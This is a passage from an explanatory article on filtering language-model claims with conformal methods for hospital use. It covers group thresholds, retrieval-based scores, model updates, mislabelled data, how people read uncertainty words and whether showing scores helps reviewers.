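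| Competition mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 described four people with that name. Filtering left only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes, which doesn't help someone asking about a different John Estes. At the 80% level, a fifth of the biographies still contain an error.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser target that requires only a given share of the remaining claims to be correct, but it saved little text from removal.

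### Separate thresholds for different groups

An average accuracy of 90% can hide much lower accuracy on hard questions. If 80% of questions are routine and 20% are hard, and the answers that pass the filter are correct 95% of the time on routine questions but only 70% on hard ones, the average is still 90%. Ye, Pan and Li, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, criticize using one threshold for all questions for the same reason. Their method learns a threshold that varies with the question's features.

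A simpler solution is to set a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as each medical specialty, but every group then needs its own labelled answers. For a 10% target, a group with nine labelled answers must use the highest of their nine thresholds, and a group with eight cannot keep any text.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines group thresholds with a different way of choosing claims. Several language models estimate the probability that each claim is true. The program sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities as it goes down the list. For claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.90, the program keeps the first three claims.

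If errors were independent and the probabilities exact, the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are true. Neither condition is likely to hold, so the program uses labelled answers to set the threshold, as before. Noh and colleagues report that their method keeps considerably more text than earlier ones at the same target.

They also object to a method that keeps more text by allowing a higher error rate for some answers than for others. A doctor who needs the same error limit for every patient could not use it.

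### Filtering answers based on retrieved documents

*Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for systems that search for documents before answering. For each document found, a program multiplies its similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and the highest product becomes the claim's score. If those similarities are 0.8 and 0.9 for the top document, the score is 0.72. In the paper's tests on Wikipedia and medical questions, filtering with this score kept up to 60% more claims than filtering without the documents. But a document can be similar to a claim without supporting it. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" closely resembles a note that rules the allergy out.

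*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied this score to questions that need several searches. With a target of 95%, between 96% and 97% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But only 4% to 31% of the claims passed the filter, and between half and nine tenths of the answers were empty.

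In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) then let the model decide when to search again. The table shows their results for GPT-6 Luna on real Google searches. The last column is calculated from the others and, like the guarantee, counts empty answers as fully supported.

| Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text | Fully supported, among all answers |
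|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

At the strictest setting, the method meets its 95% target mainly by deleting all the text in 83% of the answers. Of the remaining answers, 11% still contain an unsupported claim. The method did better on trivia questions, where it left text in 51% of the answers, and 96% of those were fully supported.

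Each threshold came from only 30 labelled answers. For a 95% target, the formula selects the highest of the 30 scores, so one answer with a high-scoring unsupported claim can determine how much text is removed across all answers.

About 10% of the surviving claims in the bottom row were unsupported. In the best of the six combinations of model and questions, the figure was 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% limit. Some of the unsupported claims may be true or merely irrelevant, but on this evidence a hospital with that limit could not let the surviving claims pass without review.

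A better score may help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small entailment models filtered claims at least as well as general language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But with every score they tried, filtering deleted many true claims when the target was strict.

### A new model version

The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on GPT-4's claims and applying them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. Some entailment scores still met the target, but not for every model, and only by deleting many more true claims.

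Another test replaced some of the correct claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled answers restored that share to the target but left many more answers empty.

A hospital should therefore ask for a fixed version of the model and set a new threshold after every update. The same applies to the program that splits answers into claims and to the search program. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) offers measures for checking whether a particular search setup is suitable for conformal methods.

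### Different patients or documents

A threshold can become unreliable when the mix of cases changes. In the example with routine and hard questions, 90% of the answers were correct overall. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 50%, that falls to 82.5%, even with the same model and threshold. Separate thresholds for each group prevent this, but they don't help if the cases within a group change. Even within one specialty, a threshold set on patients with long records may fail for new patients with hardly any notes.

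Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how changing the kind of claims affects a method that finds passages for and against a claim. The method fell up to 12.7 percentage points short of its promised rate. Setting thresholds by group greatly reduced the gap for supporting passages. They also found that a method can find relevant evidence at the promised rate and still give an unreliable verdict on whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.

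A hospital can notice such changes by continuing to send a random sample of passed claims to a reviewer. If the error rate has risen to 2%, a sample of 100 claims has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. At 0.5%, the chance is still 39%, so a single error doesn't prove that the rate has risen.

### Wrong labels

Mislabelled claims can make a threshold too low. Someone who labels the claims about the discharge letter using only the letter will mark the false allergy as correct. The lowest threshold that appears safe for that answer then drops from just above 0.89 to just above 0.17, and the allergy claim passes without review.

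Labelling mistakes also weaken the 600-claim test. If the labellers notice only half of the errors, finding none shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers that they labelled their own data. Feng and colleagues and Rehman and Yeh had language models do the labelling, and in Rehman and Yeh's tests the model that wrote the answers also labelled them. The guarantee treats these labels as correct. If one "true" label in ten is wrong, as with GPT-4o's labels in Fadeeva and colleagues' study, nobody can use the labels to establish a 0.5% error rate.

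### How people read uncertainty words

Claims that don't pass go to a reviewer, who has to interpret the score or the model's hedging. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares what uncertainty words mean to people with how models use them. It uses the probabilities that people in earlier psychology studies attached to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. "Impossible" has a value of 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99.

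They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions and converted them into numbers using the human values. The resulting scores separated right from wrong answers better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and questions. On science questions, GPT-4o's scores had an AUROC about 0.06 higher than semantic entropy, but on school mathematics they did worse than guessing.

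Models often used "possible" for answers they were much surer of than a person using the word would be. A doctor who took the word in its everyday sense would check some claims unnecessarily. The title raises the more dangerous possibility that a model writes "very likely" when it is unsure, so a doctor skips a claim that needs checking.

Duan and colleagues therefore learn a value for each expression of uncertainty from how often the answers containing it are right. Scores computed from a single answer with these values were about as good as scores from methods that need repeated answers. A hospital could show reviewers the learned number in place of the expression, but it would need answers from its own model, labelled right or wrong. The prompts also included a list of expressions to use, so the values may not apply to a model that hedges in its own way.

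### Does showing a score improve decisions?

Duan and colleagues cite research showing that the wording of uncertainty affects how much people trust and rely on a model's answer. More reliance is an improvement only if people rely on the right claims. Liu and colleagues cite a reduction in diagnostic errors of up to 41% when a system refers uncertain diagnoses to specialists. That reduction comes from sending difficult cases to someone with more expertise, so it may not apply to showing a score to the same reviewer.

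A score can save time without helping reviewers find more errors. Suppose 1,000 claims contain 20 errors, and a reviewer who reads them all notices 70%, or 14. A score flags 120 claims, including 15 of the errors. If she reads only those, and more carefully, she might notice 90% of the 15 errors, or 13 to 14, with about an eighth of the reading. But if the score flags only ten of the errors, she would find nine, and the patients would be worse off than if she had read every claim.

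A hospital could test how seeing the scores affects reviewers by giving the same claims, with known errors, to one group that sees the scores and another that doesn't. It should count the errors each group misses in flagged and unflagged claims, because reviewers who see a low uncertainty score may read the claim less carefully.
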